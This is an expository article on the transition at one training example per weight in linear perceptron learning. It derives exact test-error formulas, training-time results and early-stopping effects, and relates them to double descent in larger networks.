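# The Transition at One Example per Weight in Perceptron Learning, and What It Says About Double Descent

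## Perceptrons, examples per weight and double descent

A perceptron is the simplest kind of artificial neural network. It is a single unit that multiplies each input by an adjustable number, called a weight, and adds up the results. The classic version outputs only the sign of the sum, which sorts inputs into two classes, while the linear perceptron outputs the sum itself. A linear perceptron with N inputs has N weights, and training it by least squares is linear regression.

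Around 1990, physicists calculated how well a perceptron with N weights predicts after training on P examples. They found that its behaviour changes abruptly when P equals N. If the training data contain random errors, the perceptron's prediction error on new inputs grows without limit as P approaches N. Since 2019, researchers have studied a similar peak in much larger neural networks under the name double descent.

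The training error is the average squared difference between the unit's outputs and the given answers on the training examples, and training adjusts the weights to make it small. The test error is the same measure on examples not used in training. A low training error does not guarantee a low test error, because a model can reproduce its training answers without having learned the rule behind them.

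### Teacher, student and load ratio

Calculating test error exactly requires the right answer for every possible input, which real data seldom provide. Theorists therefore use a perceptron with fixed weights, the teacher, to label random inputs, and train a second perceptron, the student, on the labelled examples. *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) traces this set-up to the physicists Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida.

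In *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, Krogh and Hertz applied the teacher-student setup to the linear case. Each of the N inputs is +1 or −1 at random. Averaged over all 2^N possible input patterns, the squared difference between the teacher's and student's outputs equals the squared distance between their weight vectors, divided by N. On Krogh and Hertz's scale, a student with all its weights at zero has an error of 1, and a perfect copy of the teacher has an error of 0. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that for a perceptron that outputs only a sign, the error depends on the angle between the two weight vectors, because doubling every weight doesn't change the sign of the output.

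In the simplest version, the teacher makes no mistakes. *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise* (Krogh and Hertz, 1992) also treats a teacher whose labels contain random errors, called label noise. No student can predict the noise in a new test label, so the average squared test error has an unavoidable minimum. The excess error is the part above that minimum.

The central quantity is the load ratio, α = P/N, the number of training examples per weight. Fifty examples and a hundred weights give α = 0.5, and so do five million examples and ten million weights. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, justify using a ratio on the grounds that the amount of data relative to the complexity of the model is what intuitively matters for learning. Papers in statistics often use the inverse, N/P, which falls as α rises and equals α when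 both are 1.

### Counting equations and unknowns

Each training example gives one linear equation in the student's unknown weights, requiring the weighted sum of the inputs to equal the correct answer. When α is below 1, there are fewer equations than unknowns, and the weights can move in N − P independent directions without changing any output on the training set. Infinitely many settings therefore fit every example exactly. At α = 1 exactly one setting does, provided that the examples are linearly independent.

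Above α = 1, the outcome depends on whether the labels contain noise. Without noise, the teacher's weights are the only solution to the equations. Krogh and Hertz explain this geometrically, noting that N points in general position are enough to fix a hyperplane. With label noise, no weights satisfy all the equations, and least squares picks those with the smallest sum of squared errors.

A model interpolates its data when it fits every training example exactly. The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model trained in a given way can only just do this, and a model with more weights than it needs to interpolate is overparameterised. For the linear perceptron with noisy labels, the threshold is at α = 1. A model with several outputs has several equations to satisfy per example, so in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and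 colleagues (2019) estimate the number of weights needed for interpolation by multiplying the number of examples by the number of outputs.

Below the threshold, many sets of weights fit the examples exactly, and something has to select one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with two weights and a single example. The inputs are 1 and 2 and the answer is 1, so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit. The pairs (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (−3, 2) all fit, but for a new input of (1, 0) they predict 1, 0 and −3. Training error can't be used to choose between them because it is zero for all three. The pair with the smallest sum of squares, (0.2, 0.4), is called the minimum-norm solution or, in older papers, the pseudo-inverse solution.

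Gradient descent, the standard training method, reaches that pair without an explicit constraint to keep the weights small. Each step changes the weights in the direction that reduces the training error fastest, and for a linear unit the change due to one example is a multiple of that example's inputs. In the small case, every step is therefore along the direction (1, 2). Weights that start at (0, 0) move along that line until they reach the line of exact fits at (0.2, 0.4). The two lines cross at a right angle, so this point is the exact fit nearest to zero.

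The same reasoning covers any number of examples. Each step is a combination of the training inputs, so no step changes the weights in a direction perpendicular to all of them. Every other exact fit is the minimum-norm fit plus a component in such a direction, which makes the weight vector longer. Zhao also shows that ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector to the training loss, approaches the same solution as the penalty shrinks to zero.

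This selection depends on the starting weights and on which quantities gradient descent adjusts. If the weights do not start at zero, plain gradient descent never removes any part of them that lies in the perpendicular directions. If each weight is the square of the number that gradient descent adjusts, and those numbers start close to zero, training on Zhao's single equation leads towards (0, 0.5) instead. In a network with several layers, the output depends on products of weights, so the minimum-norm rule may not hold.

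### Learning curves and model-size curves

A learning curve plots test error for a fixed model as the training set grows, while a model-size curve plots it for a fixed training set as the model grows. Either curve can pass through α = 1. A perceptron with 100 weights that receives 50, then 100, then 200 examples has load ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2. Fitting perceptrons with 50, 100 and 200 weights to 100 examples gives the same ratios in reverse order. Loog and colleagues point out that the physics papers of 1989 and 1990 contain learning curves with a peak, whereas Belkin and colleagues drew model-size curves.

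On a learning curve, a peak in error at α = 1 means that extra data can make predictions worse while α rises towards 1. On a model-size curve, it means that a model already too large for its data may improve if it is made even larger.

The two curves share an axis, but they coincide only where the error depends on P and N only through their ratio. That holds for large perceptrons in the teacher and student set-up, where adding a student weight also adds an input and a teacher weight. Enlarging a practical network usually leaves the task unchanged, so the larger network may be able to represent the right answer more closely. Its curve can therefore have the same peak as the perceptron's but differ everywhere else.

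### The U-shaped curve and the second descent

In the classical view, test error plotted against model size forms a U. A model with too few weights misses real structure in the data, and one with too many fits chance features of the sample, so test error should be lowest at some size in between. On this view, zero training error is a warning sign of overfitting. A double-descent curve follows the U up to the interpolation threshold, peaks there, and then falls again.

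Trefethen (2026), in *Double Descent*, gives an example that needs no neural network. He samples the function tanh(10x), a smooth step from −1 up to 1, at 51 evenly spaced points between x = −1 and x = 1, fits polynomials of degree 0 to 100 by least squares, and measures each polynomial's largest error anywhere on the interval. This error falls until a degree of about 20, then rises as the polynomials begin to swing wildly between the sample points near the two ends. It peaks at more than ten million at degree 50, where the polynomial has 51 coefficients, one for each point. The error falls again from degree 50 to degree 58.

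In terms of the load ratio, the first descent ends near α = 2.4, the peak lies at α = 1, and the second descent continues to about α = 0.86. Beyond degree 50, infinitely many polynomials pass through all 51 points, and Trefethen's software selects one with an approximate pseudo-inverse, which favours small coefficients and so reduces the swings. The samples contain no noise, and the peak arises because no polynomial equals tanh(10x) exactly. A similar problem can arise when a perceptron cannot represent its teacher exactly.

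Trefethen notes that, despite the second descent, the high-degree polynomials remain some distance from the function however large the degree, and that more targeted methods do better on so simple a problem. He also asks whether anyone before 2019 had put together the two halves of the curve, the first discovered in 1901 and the second based on methods from the 1970s. The question may still be open for polynomials, but Loog and colleagues had already answered it for linear classifiers, citing papers going back to 1989.

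### Bias and variance

Statisticians explain the U by splitting the test error into parts. Imagine training the same model many times, each time on a fresh sample of P examples. The bias is the gap between the average of the resulting predictions and the right answer. The variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their average. The expected squared test error equals the squared bias, plus the variance, plus the label noise. Double descent does not contradict this identity. The U follows only if we also assume that variance keeps rising as a model grows, and Zhao attributes double descent largely to the failure of that assumption. At the threshold, only one setting of the weights fits the data, and it has to reproduce every error in the labels, however much distortion that requires. With more weights, there are more exact fits, and the one with the smallest norm is less sensitive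 to the noise. The bias returns, however, because a minimum-norm student has zero weight in every direction that the training inputs do not cover, so it misses any component of the teacher in those directions.

The second descent therefore requires many exact fits and a training method that tends to select a simple one. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that combining a very flexible model with a preference for simple solutions is a sound approach for any kind of model, and that double descent is not peculiar to neural networks, since simple linear models also show it. If he is right, the perceptron is a reasonable place to look for the mechanism. A network could still have a similarly shaped peak for additional reasons that don't apply to a linear unit.

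### Phase transitions

A phase transition occurs when some property of a system changes non-smoothly as a control parameter, such as temperature, passes a critical value. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, distinguishes first-order transitions, in which a basic property jumps, from continuous ones, in which the change is sudden but gentler. For the perceptron, the control parameter is α, the number of examples per weight. With a teacher that makes no errors, the student's test error falls steadily as α rises, reaches zero at α = 1 and stays there, so the curve has a corner but no jump. With label noise, the test error instead diverges at α = 1.

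Strictly speaking, no finite system has a phase transition. Kadanoff argues that a finite magnet's properties follow from a sum of finitely many smooth terms, which has no corners or jumps. Adding atoms makes the change steeper, but only an infinite magnet has a true discontinuity. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, explains why treating systems as infinite is still useful. A bucket of water holds finitely many molecules, about 10^25, but it freezes so sharply at 0°C that the change is discontinuous for practical purposes.

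In the perceptron, the corresponding limit lets P and N grow without bound while α stays fixed. The counting argument holds without this limit, since two independent examples are enough to determine two weights. The error curve requires it because a small perceptron can take only a few values of α, and its error depends on which examples it receives. In a large perceptron, as Krogh and Hertz observe, the choice of examples no longer matters, and a single curve describes nearly every training run.

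### From the perceptron to large networks

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, list the interpolation threshold, where a network can just fit its training set, as deep learning's counterpart to a phase transition point. They trace the essential structure of double descent back to the perceptron, but note that a complete theory for nonlinear deep networks is still missing. If the parallel holds, we would expect test error to peak at the threshold, with a higher peak for noisier labels and a lower one under weight decay (the usual form of the ridge penalty in neural networks). We would also expect training to be unusually slow near the threshold.

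Some of this may not carry over to deep networks. In a linear perceptron, the number of weights equals the number of independent ways the outputs can vary, but in a deep network the two numbers may differ greatly. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) raises this objection to parameter counts, and also notes that double descent is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size. This leaves open which features of the perceptron transition should appear in large networks, and whether they do.

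## Exact error of the linear perceptron below and above one example per weight

The peak in a linear perceptron's error at α = 1 follows from two formulas, one for each side of the threshold. Both assume that the N inputs vary independently, each with mean zero and variance one, so that no direction in input space is special. The output is the plain weighted sum of the inputs. Under these assumptions, the excess error equals the squared distance between the student's and teacher's weight vectors. (Krogh and Hertz also divide the output by √N, which is why their error is divided by N.) A student whose weights are all zero has an excess error of S, the squared length of the teacher's weight vector.

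### Labels without noise

When there are fewer examples than weights, the minimum-norm student matches the teacher in the P dimensions that the training inputs span and is zero in the rest. Its error is the squared length of the teacher's component in those remaining dimensions. Since the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the spanned dimensions contain, on average, a fraction P/N of the teacher's squared length. The average error is therefore S(1 − P/N), or S(1 − α).

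We can check this with Zhao's single example, which has inputs 1 and 2. A teacher with weights (1, 0) gives the answer 1, and the minimum-norm student has weights (0.2, 0.4), at a squared distance of 0.8 from the teacher. A teacher with weights (0, 1) gives the answer 2, and the student has weights (0.4, 0.8), at a squared distance of 0.2. The average over the two teachers is 0.5, which equals S(1 − α) for S = 1 and α = 0.5. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) average over all N coordinate directions in the same way to obtain the formula for Gaussian inputs. In a large perceptron, nearly every teacher gives about the same error, so averaging changes little. With 100 weights, 50 Gaussian examples and S = 1, the error is typically between 0.43 and 0.57.

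From α = 1 onwards, where the examples cover every dimension, the error is zero.

This result assumes that training starts from zero weights. Krogh and Hertz also solved the case of random starting weights whose squared length is w₀² times the teacher's. Training doesn't change the part of these weights that lies in the uncovered dimensions, so the error below α = 1 rises to (1 + w₀²)S(1 − α). If the starting weights are as long as the teacher's, the trained student predicts worse than a student whose weights are all zero until α reaches 0.5. Above α = 1, the starting weights don't affect the final error.

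### Labels with noise

Suppose that each training label contains an independent random error with variance σ². Below α = 1, the student fits every label exactly, including its error. To fit the error in one label without changing the other P − 1 outputs, the weights must move perpendicular to the other P − 1 input vectors. If the example's own input vector has a component of length d perpendicular to those vectors, an error of η in its label moves the weights by a distance η/d.

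The size of d depends on how many dimensions the other examples leave free. An input vector has an average squared length of N, one unit for each dimension, and the other examples take up P − 1 dimensions. The average of d² is therefore N − P + 1. In a large perceptron d² stays close to this average, so each noisy label adds about σ²/(N − P) to the squared error. All P labels together add σ²P/(N − P), which equals σ²α/(1 − α).

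Above α = 1, the student has too few weights to fit all the label errors, and they partly cancel. The same argument works with examples and inputs exchanged. The values of one input across the P examples form a vector, and the other N − 1 inputs can reproduce all of it except a part whose squared length averages P − N + 1. Only that part carries information about the input's own weight, so the noise causes an average squared error of about σ²/(P − N) in each weight. The N weights together give σ²N/(P − N), or σ²/(α − 1). The full results for a large perceptron are:

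- For α < 1, excess error = S(1 − α) + σ²α/(1 − α).
- For α > 1, excess error = σ²/(α − 1).

The term containing S is the squared bias, and the terms containing σ² are the variance. Replacing α with 1/α turns one variance term into the other. Label noise therefore adds the same amount of error whether the perceptron has half as many examples as weights or twice as many.

Statisticians derived half of this result before physicists did. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) credits Leo Breiman and David Freedman with solving the Gaussian case in 1983 for models with no more weights than examples, and extends the solution to models with more. Hastie and colleagues show that non-Gaussian inputs give the same curve in the limit if they are independent, with mean zero, variance one and no extreme outliers. This covers the random +1 and −1 inputs of Krogh and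 Hertz. Hastie and colleagues also show that σ²/(α − 1) still holds above the threshold for a broad class of correlated inputs. Below the threshold, correlations affect the error, which then depends on whether the teacher's weights lie in directions where the inputs vary a lot or a little.

Assuming uncorrelated inputs is therefore more restrictive for overparameterised students. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) calls the Gaussian result well known. It describes uncorrelated inputs as white noise that is often of little practical use in machine learning, and uses them to make the proof clear before moving to a more general case.

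### A worked example

The table below gives the values from the formulas for a teacher with S = 1 and label noise of variance σ² = 0.2. Krogh and Hertz plotted the error against P/N for this noise level in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, and their curve peaks at P/N = 1. The last column uses a result from Hastie and colleagues for the squared length of the student's weight vector.

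| Load ratio α | Missed part of teacher | Error from noise | Excess error | Squared length of student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 1.90 | 2.70 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

The error starts at 1 with no data and falls at first, because each new example adds more information about the teacher than noise. The two effects balance at α = 1 − σ/√S, which is about 0.55 here, and the error there is 0.69. From that point until α = 1, extra examples make the student worse. Its error passes 1, the error of a student with zero weights, at α = 0.8, and does not fall below 1 again until α = 1.2. It returns to 0.69 at α ≈ 1.29. With 1,000 weights, a student trained on about 550 examples outperforms one trained on any larger number up to about 1,290.

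The abstract of *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes the same effect for the solution that gradient descent finds. The extra examples still contain useful information, but unpenalised least squares uses the data poorly. Someone with 1,000 examples and 1,000 weights could obtain an error of 0.69 by discarding 450 of the examples at random. A suitable ridge penalty prevents most of the increase in error without discarding any examples.

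The noise level determines the width of the peak. The student does worse than one with zero weights whenever α is within σ²/S of 1. With σ² = 0.001, this range runs only from α = 0.999 to α = 1.001, so an experiment with widely spaced values of α could miss the peak. If σ² is at least S, the dip below the threshold disappears, and Hastie and colleagues point out that an overparameterised student then always does worse than one with zero weights.

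The table also shows a limitation of this model as an explanation of why large networks work well. As α decreases from 1, the error goes through a second descent, but it falls only to 0.69, far above the 0.2 at α = 2, and then rises back to 1 as α approaches zero. For a perceptron that can represent its teacher exactly and has uncorrelated inputs, the lowest errors always occur when there are more examples than weights.

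### The spectrum of the input correlations

Physicists usually derive the noise terms from the input correlation matrix. Each entry is the product of two inputs, summed over the training examples and divided by N. The matrix's eigenvectors are N perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue λ measures how much the training inputs vary along its direction. Along directions where λ is zero, the examples contain no information about the teacher's weights, and training leaves the student's weights unchanged.

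In a direction where λ is not zero, the student recovers the teacher's component but adds an error with an average square of σ²/(Nλ). This error grows as λ shrinks because the training inputs then barely vary along that direction, so fitting even a little label noise can require a large change in the weights. For a new input with a typical component along that direction, the large weight error produces a large prediction error.

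A direction with a small eigenvalue can therefore add far more error than one with an eigenvalue of zero. A direction that the student ignores adds S/N to the error on average, because the student misses the teacher's component along it. A direction that the student fits adds σ²/(Nλ), which is larger whenever λ is below σ²/S. In the worked example, the student would do better to ignore every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.2, but unpenalised least squares fits every direction with a nonzero eigenvalue.

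Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, use this picture to explain the peak. For large P and N, a result known as the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the proportion of eigenvalues of each size. The non-zero ones fill the interval between λ₋ = (1 − √α)² and λ₊ = (1 + √α)², with density

ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πλ).

If α is below 1, a further fraction 1 − α of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, one for each of the N − P directions that the examples do not span.

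The non-zero eigenvalues run from 0.086 to 2.9 at α = 0.5 and from 0.17 to 5.8 at α = 2, so both spectra have a gap above zero. At α = 1 they run from 0 to 4 and the gap closes. The density near zero then grows as 1/√λ, which makes the average of 1/λ infinite. For every other value of α the average is finite. Integrating ρ(λ)/λ over the interval gives 1/(α − 1) above the threshold and α/(1 − α) below it, and multiplying by σ² recovers the two noise terms.

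The spectrum also explains how fast the error diverges. Close to α = 1, the lower edge of the interval is roughly (α − 1)²/4. At α = 1.1 it is 0.0024, so the direction in which the inputs vary least multiplies the noise by about 420. But few eigenvalues lie so close to the edge, so the average multiplier is only 10. The total error therefore grows as 1/|α − 1| rather than 1/(α − 1)². The same small eigenvalues slow training near the threshold, because gradient descent takes longest in the directions where the inputs vary least.

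### Noise in the weight updates

In the 1990 paper by Krogh and Hertz, the error also diverges at α = 1, but the teacher labels every training example correctly and the noise is a random disturbance that acts on each weight throughout training. T, the usual symbol for temperature, sets the strength of this disturbance. In their 1992 paper, Krogh and Hertz treat disturbances that keep changing separately from errors in the labels, which stay fixed during training and which they call static noise.

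Above α = 1, the two kinds of noise lead to the same formula. Training pulls the weights towards the teacher along each direction at a rate equal to that direction's eigenvalue λ, while the disturbance keeps pushing them away. The squared error along each direction settles at an average of T/λ on Krogh and Hertz's scale. Averaging over the spectrum gives T/(α − 1), the label-noise result with T in place of σ², which falls off as T/α when there are many examples per weight.

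Below α = 1, nothing pulls the weights back along the N − P directions that the training inputs don't cover, so the weights drift at random along them. After a training time t, this drift has added an error of 2T(1 − α)t, which grows without limit. With T = 0.2 and α = 0.5, it adds 0.2 per unit of time. In contrast, label noise of variance 0.2 at the same load ratio adds 0.2 in total, however long training lasts, because it changes the weights only along the directions that the inputs cover.

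Therefore, only label noise produces the double-descent curve in a fully trained perceptron. With noise in the updates, the long-time error is infinite for all α below 1 and falls as α rises above 1, so it has only one descent. Krogh and Hertz found in 1992 that weight decay dampens the drift. They also found that noise added to the student's output during training acts much like weight noise above the threshold, while noise added to the inputs acts on average like weight decay and can reduce the error.

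### The phase transition and finite perceptrons

Krogh and Hertz call the change at α = 1 a phase transition because training time diverges there, as relaxation time does in physical systems near a critical point. The error curve also supports the term. Without noise, its slope jumps from −S to zero at α = 1, and any label noise, however weak, makes the error there infinite instead of zero.

These statements describe the limit of infinitely many weights, but for Gaussian inputs Belkin and colleagues give the average error at any size. The noise-free part, S(1 − P/N), stays the same. In the noise terms, N − P becomes N − P − 1 below the threshold, and P − N becomes P − N − 1 above it. For 100 weights and the noise level of the worked example, the average error is 2.1 at α = 0.9 and 2.2 at α = 1.1, compared with 1.9 and 2.0 from the limiting formula. At α = 0.5 and α = 2, the differences are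 below 0.01.

The correction arises because d² varies from one training set to another, and the average of 1/d² is larger than 1 divided by the average of d². When P equals N, any one input vector has only one dimension outside the span of the others. Its component along that dimension is sometimes so close to zero that the average of 1/d² is infinite. The average error is infinite when P is N − 1, N or N + 1, so a perceptron with ten weights has an infinite average error at α = 0.9 and α = 1.1 as well as at α = 1.

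Almost every training set gives a finite error at P = N. The average is infinite because of rare sets whose examples are nearly dependent. An experiment that averages a few runs will therefore show a high but unstable peak, with a typical height that grows roughly in proportion to N.

Sollich (1994), in *Learning in large linear perceptrons and why the thermodynamic limit is relevant*, asked how large a perceptron must be for the limiting formulas to apply. He calculated the first correction to the average error, which is proportional to 1/N, and defined the critical size as the N at which this correction would be as large as the limiting result. The formulas are reliable when N is much larger than the critical size. For any amount of label noise and weight decay, the critical size is at most 1/(1 − α) below the threshold and (3α + 1)/(α(α − 1)) above it. It is below 5 if α is less than 0.8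 or more than 1.72. At α = 0.99, the bound is 100.

Sollich concluded that the theory can describe perceptrons with a few tens or hundreds of weights, despite a widespread suspicion that methods from statistical physics work only for systems with about 10²³ parts. Advani and colleagues supported this conclusion with simulations. They trained students with 300 weights at α = 0.5, 1 and 2, using the same ratio of S to σ² as in the worked example, and the training and test errors over 20 runs closely followed the theory throughout training. Sollich also found that a finite perceptron has a broader eigenvalue spectrum, so some eigenvalues fall below the limiting edge.

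### Three conditions for the divergence

The formulas depend on random inputs and a known teacher. Schaeffer, Robertson and colleagues, in *Divergence at the Interpolation Threshold*, avoid both assumptions by writing out the prediction error for a single test input and a given training set. Apart from the bias of an overparameterised model, it is a sum over directions, and each term is the product of three factors:

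(1/s) × (component of the test input along the direction) × (component of the residual errors along the direction).

Here s is a singular value of the training inputs, equal to √(Nλ) in the notation above. The residual errors are the mistakes that the best possible linear model would make on the training labels. A term can become very large only if s is small but nonzero and the other two factors are also nonzero.

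In the perceptron with label noise, new inputs vary equally in all directions and the noise affects every direction that the examples cover. Only the singular values depend on α. Schaeffer and colleagues explain why the smallest singular value shrinks as examples accumulate. The first example lies along one direction, and the second usually lies partly along the same direction, so it adds less variation along a new one. As P approaches N, each further example is less likely to have a large component along a direction that the earlier ones missed. Once P exceeds N, additional examples add variation along the directions that had little, and the smallest singular value grows again.

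They tested the account with ordinary linear regression on synthetic data from a teacher and on three real datasets, covering house prices in California, diabetes and life expectancy. The test error rose sharply at the interpolation threshold in all four. They then removed one condition at a time:

- Setting all singular values below a chosen cutoff to zero reduced the peak or eliminated it. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, note that ridge regression has a similar effect, since it keeps the smallest singular value away from zero.
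- Projecting the test inputs onto the directions in which the training inputs vary most also reduced or eliminated the peak, although the fitted weights stayed the same.
- Replacing every label with the prediction of a linear model fitted to the whole dataset eliminated the peak, because a linear model could then fit the labels without error.

Removing the residual errors in the last of these experiments is the real-data equivalent of setting σ² to zero. *Double Descent Demystified*, a later version for the conference blog ICLR Blogposts, reports an opposite experiment that supports the same account. Concentrating the residual errors along the directions with the smallest singular values raised the test error by a factor of 10 to 1,000 and did not change the training error.

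Residual errors can also arise without random noise, when the true rule is nonlinear or a linear model lacks some relevant inputs. The peak in Trefethen's polynomial fits has a cause of this kind. The formula of Belkin and colleagues gives the exact effect of missing inputs by adding the squared length of the teacher's weights on those inputs to σ². A student that receives inputs with a total squared weight of 1 and lacks others with a total of 0.2 has the same peak as in the worked example, even though the teacher's outputs contain no noise.

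The three conditions allow the peak to lie away from α = 1. Small singular values are most likely at α = 1 when the inputs are random and independent, but other data can differ. Li and Sonthalia (2024), in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*, argue that the peak's position depends on both the eigenvalues and the eigenvectors of the input correlations, and they give two simple cases in which the peak occurs where examples outnumber weights. Under the assumptions of Hastie and colleagues, the error of unpenalised least squares falls steadily throughout that region, so a peak there requires different data or a different fitting method.

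## Exact results on training time near the threshold

The error formulas for the linear perceptron apply to training that continues until the weights stop changing. Near α = 1 this can take an extremely long time, because the small eigenvalues that amplify label noise also slow gradient descent.

### Critical slowing down

Krogh and Hertz solved the training process by following the gap between student and teacher along each eigenvector of the input correlation matrix. The gap along each eigenvector shrinks independently, in proportion to e^(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue and t is the training time. With λ = 1, training closes 63% of the gap in one time unit. With λ = 0.01, the same progress takes 100 units.

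The slowest direction determines how long the whole student takes to settle. Since the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is (√α − 1)², the settling time is 1/(√α − 1)². This is about 12 time units at α = 0.5, 380 at α = 0.9 and 40,000 at α = 0.99. It grows without limit as α approaches 1, which physicists call critical slowing down. Beyond the threshold it falls again, to about 6 units at α = 2.

The number of training steps is the training time divided by the learning rate. Near the threshold, the largest eigenvalue is about 4, and gradient descent becomes unstable if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by that eigenvalue, or about 0.5. At α = 0.99, the settling time is therefore at least 80,000 steps.

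At α = 1 the eigenvalues extend down to zero, so the student has no finite settling time. Without label noise, the error falls only as t^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as much training. For S = 1, the error is about 1/√(2πt), which is 0.04 after 100 time units and 0.004 after 10,000. Reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 1,600 units, compared with fewer than 14 at α = 2. Just above the threshold, the error follows the same power law until the settling time and then falls exponentially.

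Weight decay limits the slowdown because it adds its strength to every eigenvalue. At a strength of 0.01, the settling time cannot exceed 100 units at any load ratio.

Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues argue in *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* that slow training alone can produce the peak when labels contain no noise. Their upper bound on the error after a fixed number of steps peaks near α = 1, where the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is lowest. However, the bound treats the entire error as if it shrank at the rate of the slowest direction, and few directions are that slow. In Krogh and Hertz's model, an extra example never lowers an eigenvalue, so the noise-free error at any fixed training time falls steadily as α rises. Kuzborskij and colleagues did find a peak in simulations with 20 noise-free examples and up to 100 weights. Whether stopping early creates a peak may therefore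 depend on how the inputs and the teacher change as the model grows.

### Overtraining and early stopping

Advani and colleagues extended the calculation to noisy labels. For a student that starts at zero, the average squared error along a direction with eigenvalue λ is

(S/N) e^(−2λt) + (σ²/(Nλ)) (1 − e^(−λt))².

The part containing S is what the student has yet to learn about the teacher, and it shrinks with time. The part containing σ² is the label noise that the student has absorbed, and it grows. The balance between them depends on λ:

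- The directions where λ is zero, which Advani and colleagues call the frozen subspace, contribute a constant error that more training neither reduces nor increases.
- Where λ is large, gradient descent quickly learns the teacher's component, and the noise adds little.
- Where λ is small but not zero, learning is slow and the noise eventually adds a large error.

Test error can therefore fall and then rise, which is called overtraining. The rise is modest at α = 0.5 and α = 2 and largest at α = 1, where the gap in the spectrum closes.

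Even at the threshold, α = 1, the error rises slowly after its minimum. In the earlier worked example, with S = 1 and σ² = 0.2, the formula gives a minimum error of about 0.37 after 3 time units. The error passes 1, the value for a student with zero weights, after about 60 units, and reaches 13 after 10,000. It grows roughly as the square root of training time, so it would become infinite only after infinite training. An experiment with a fixed training time will therefore show a lower peak.

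Early stopping, which means ending training before the test error rises, is an effective remedy. For a single direction, the best time to stop is

t = (1/λ) ln(1 + λS/σ²).

In the worked example, the best stopping time is 1.8 units for λ = 1 and about 4 for λ = 0.1, and it approaches 5 as λ goes to zero. These times are close together even though the settling times differ enormously, so a single stopping time suits most directions reasonably well. It comes long before much noise has built up in the slowest directions.

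Advani and colleagues compared early stopping with the best ridge penalty, which no other method can beat when the inputs, noise and teacher weights are all Gaussian. The two methods' total test errors differed by less than 3%, and the gap was largest near α = 1. In the worked example, full training gives an excess error of 1.90 at α = 0.9 and an infinite one at α = 1. The best penalty lowers these to 0.40 and 0.36, so the peak disappears.

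The remedy requires small starting weights. Large starting weights do harm below the threshold, where part of them never decays, and also near α = 1, because training has to stop before they decay.

The same equations may explain why neural networks take only slightly longer to fit random labels than correct ones. When α is below 1, the time needed to reach a given low training error grows only logarithmically with the noise variance.

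Advani and colleagues also analysed deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but still compute a weighted sum of their inputs. When such a network has one output and starts from small weights, the extra layers mainly speed up or slow down learning in all directions by a common factor. Training begins with a plateau, but the network still learns directions with small eigenvalues last, and the weights along directions with zero eigenvalues do not change.

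### Nonlinear students and handwritten digits

To test whether these results apply to nonlinear networks, Advani and colleagues simulated students with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output zero when their input is negative. They kept the hidden layer's random weights fixed and trained only the output weights, so the number of hidden units corresponded to N. The teacher had 30 hidden units and 15 inputs, and the signal-to-noise ratio was 1. They trained students with 1 to 16,326 hidden units on 300 examples and averaged the results over 50 random seeds at each size.

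Overtraining peaked near 300 hidden units, where α = 1. The small eigenvalues of the hidden-layer correlations roughly followed the spectrum of the linear model. With early stopping, the largest student performed best, although it had 54 times as many hidden units as there were examples. After very long training, the best student had only about 60 hidden units, so there was a second descent, but it did not reach the lowest error. At a higher signal-to-noise ratio of 10, the largest student performed best even without early stopping.

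They then trained both layers. Overtraining peaked where the total number of weights roughly equaled the number of examples, which means about 19 hidden units for 15 inputs. The test error at the peak appeared to level off instead of growing without limit, so the linear theory predicted the peak's position better than its height.

Their test on real data used 1,024 MNIST images of handwritten sevens and nines, each with 784 pixels. The largest students again did best, and the researchers report a peak at the expected place. This evidence is weaker, however. Limited computing power restricted students to 1,740 hidden units and training to 5,000 passes through the data, compared with 75,000 to 150,000 in the other simulations. Critical slowing down should blunt the peak when training is this short. Also, when both layers are trained, even two hidden units give more weights than examples, which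 leaves almost no room to observe the rise to the peak.

### Features learned at different speeds

Test error can also fall, rise and fall again as training continues, a pattern known as epoch-wise double descent (an epoch is one pass through the training data). *Multi-Scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) reproduced this pattern in a linear student with two groups of input features. The teacher depends equally on both groups, but the student receives one group on a much smaller scale. In the paper's formulas, the student learns each group at a rate proportional to the square of its scale, so it learns a group that is a hundred times smaller in scale 10,000 times more slowly.

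The error rises in the middle of training even if the labels contain no noise. Until the student learns the slow features, their contribution to the labels acts like noise, just as missing inputs do. The student's weights on the fast features overfit this apparent noise. Once the student learns the slow features, the apparent noise disappears and the error falls again.

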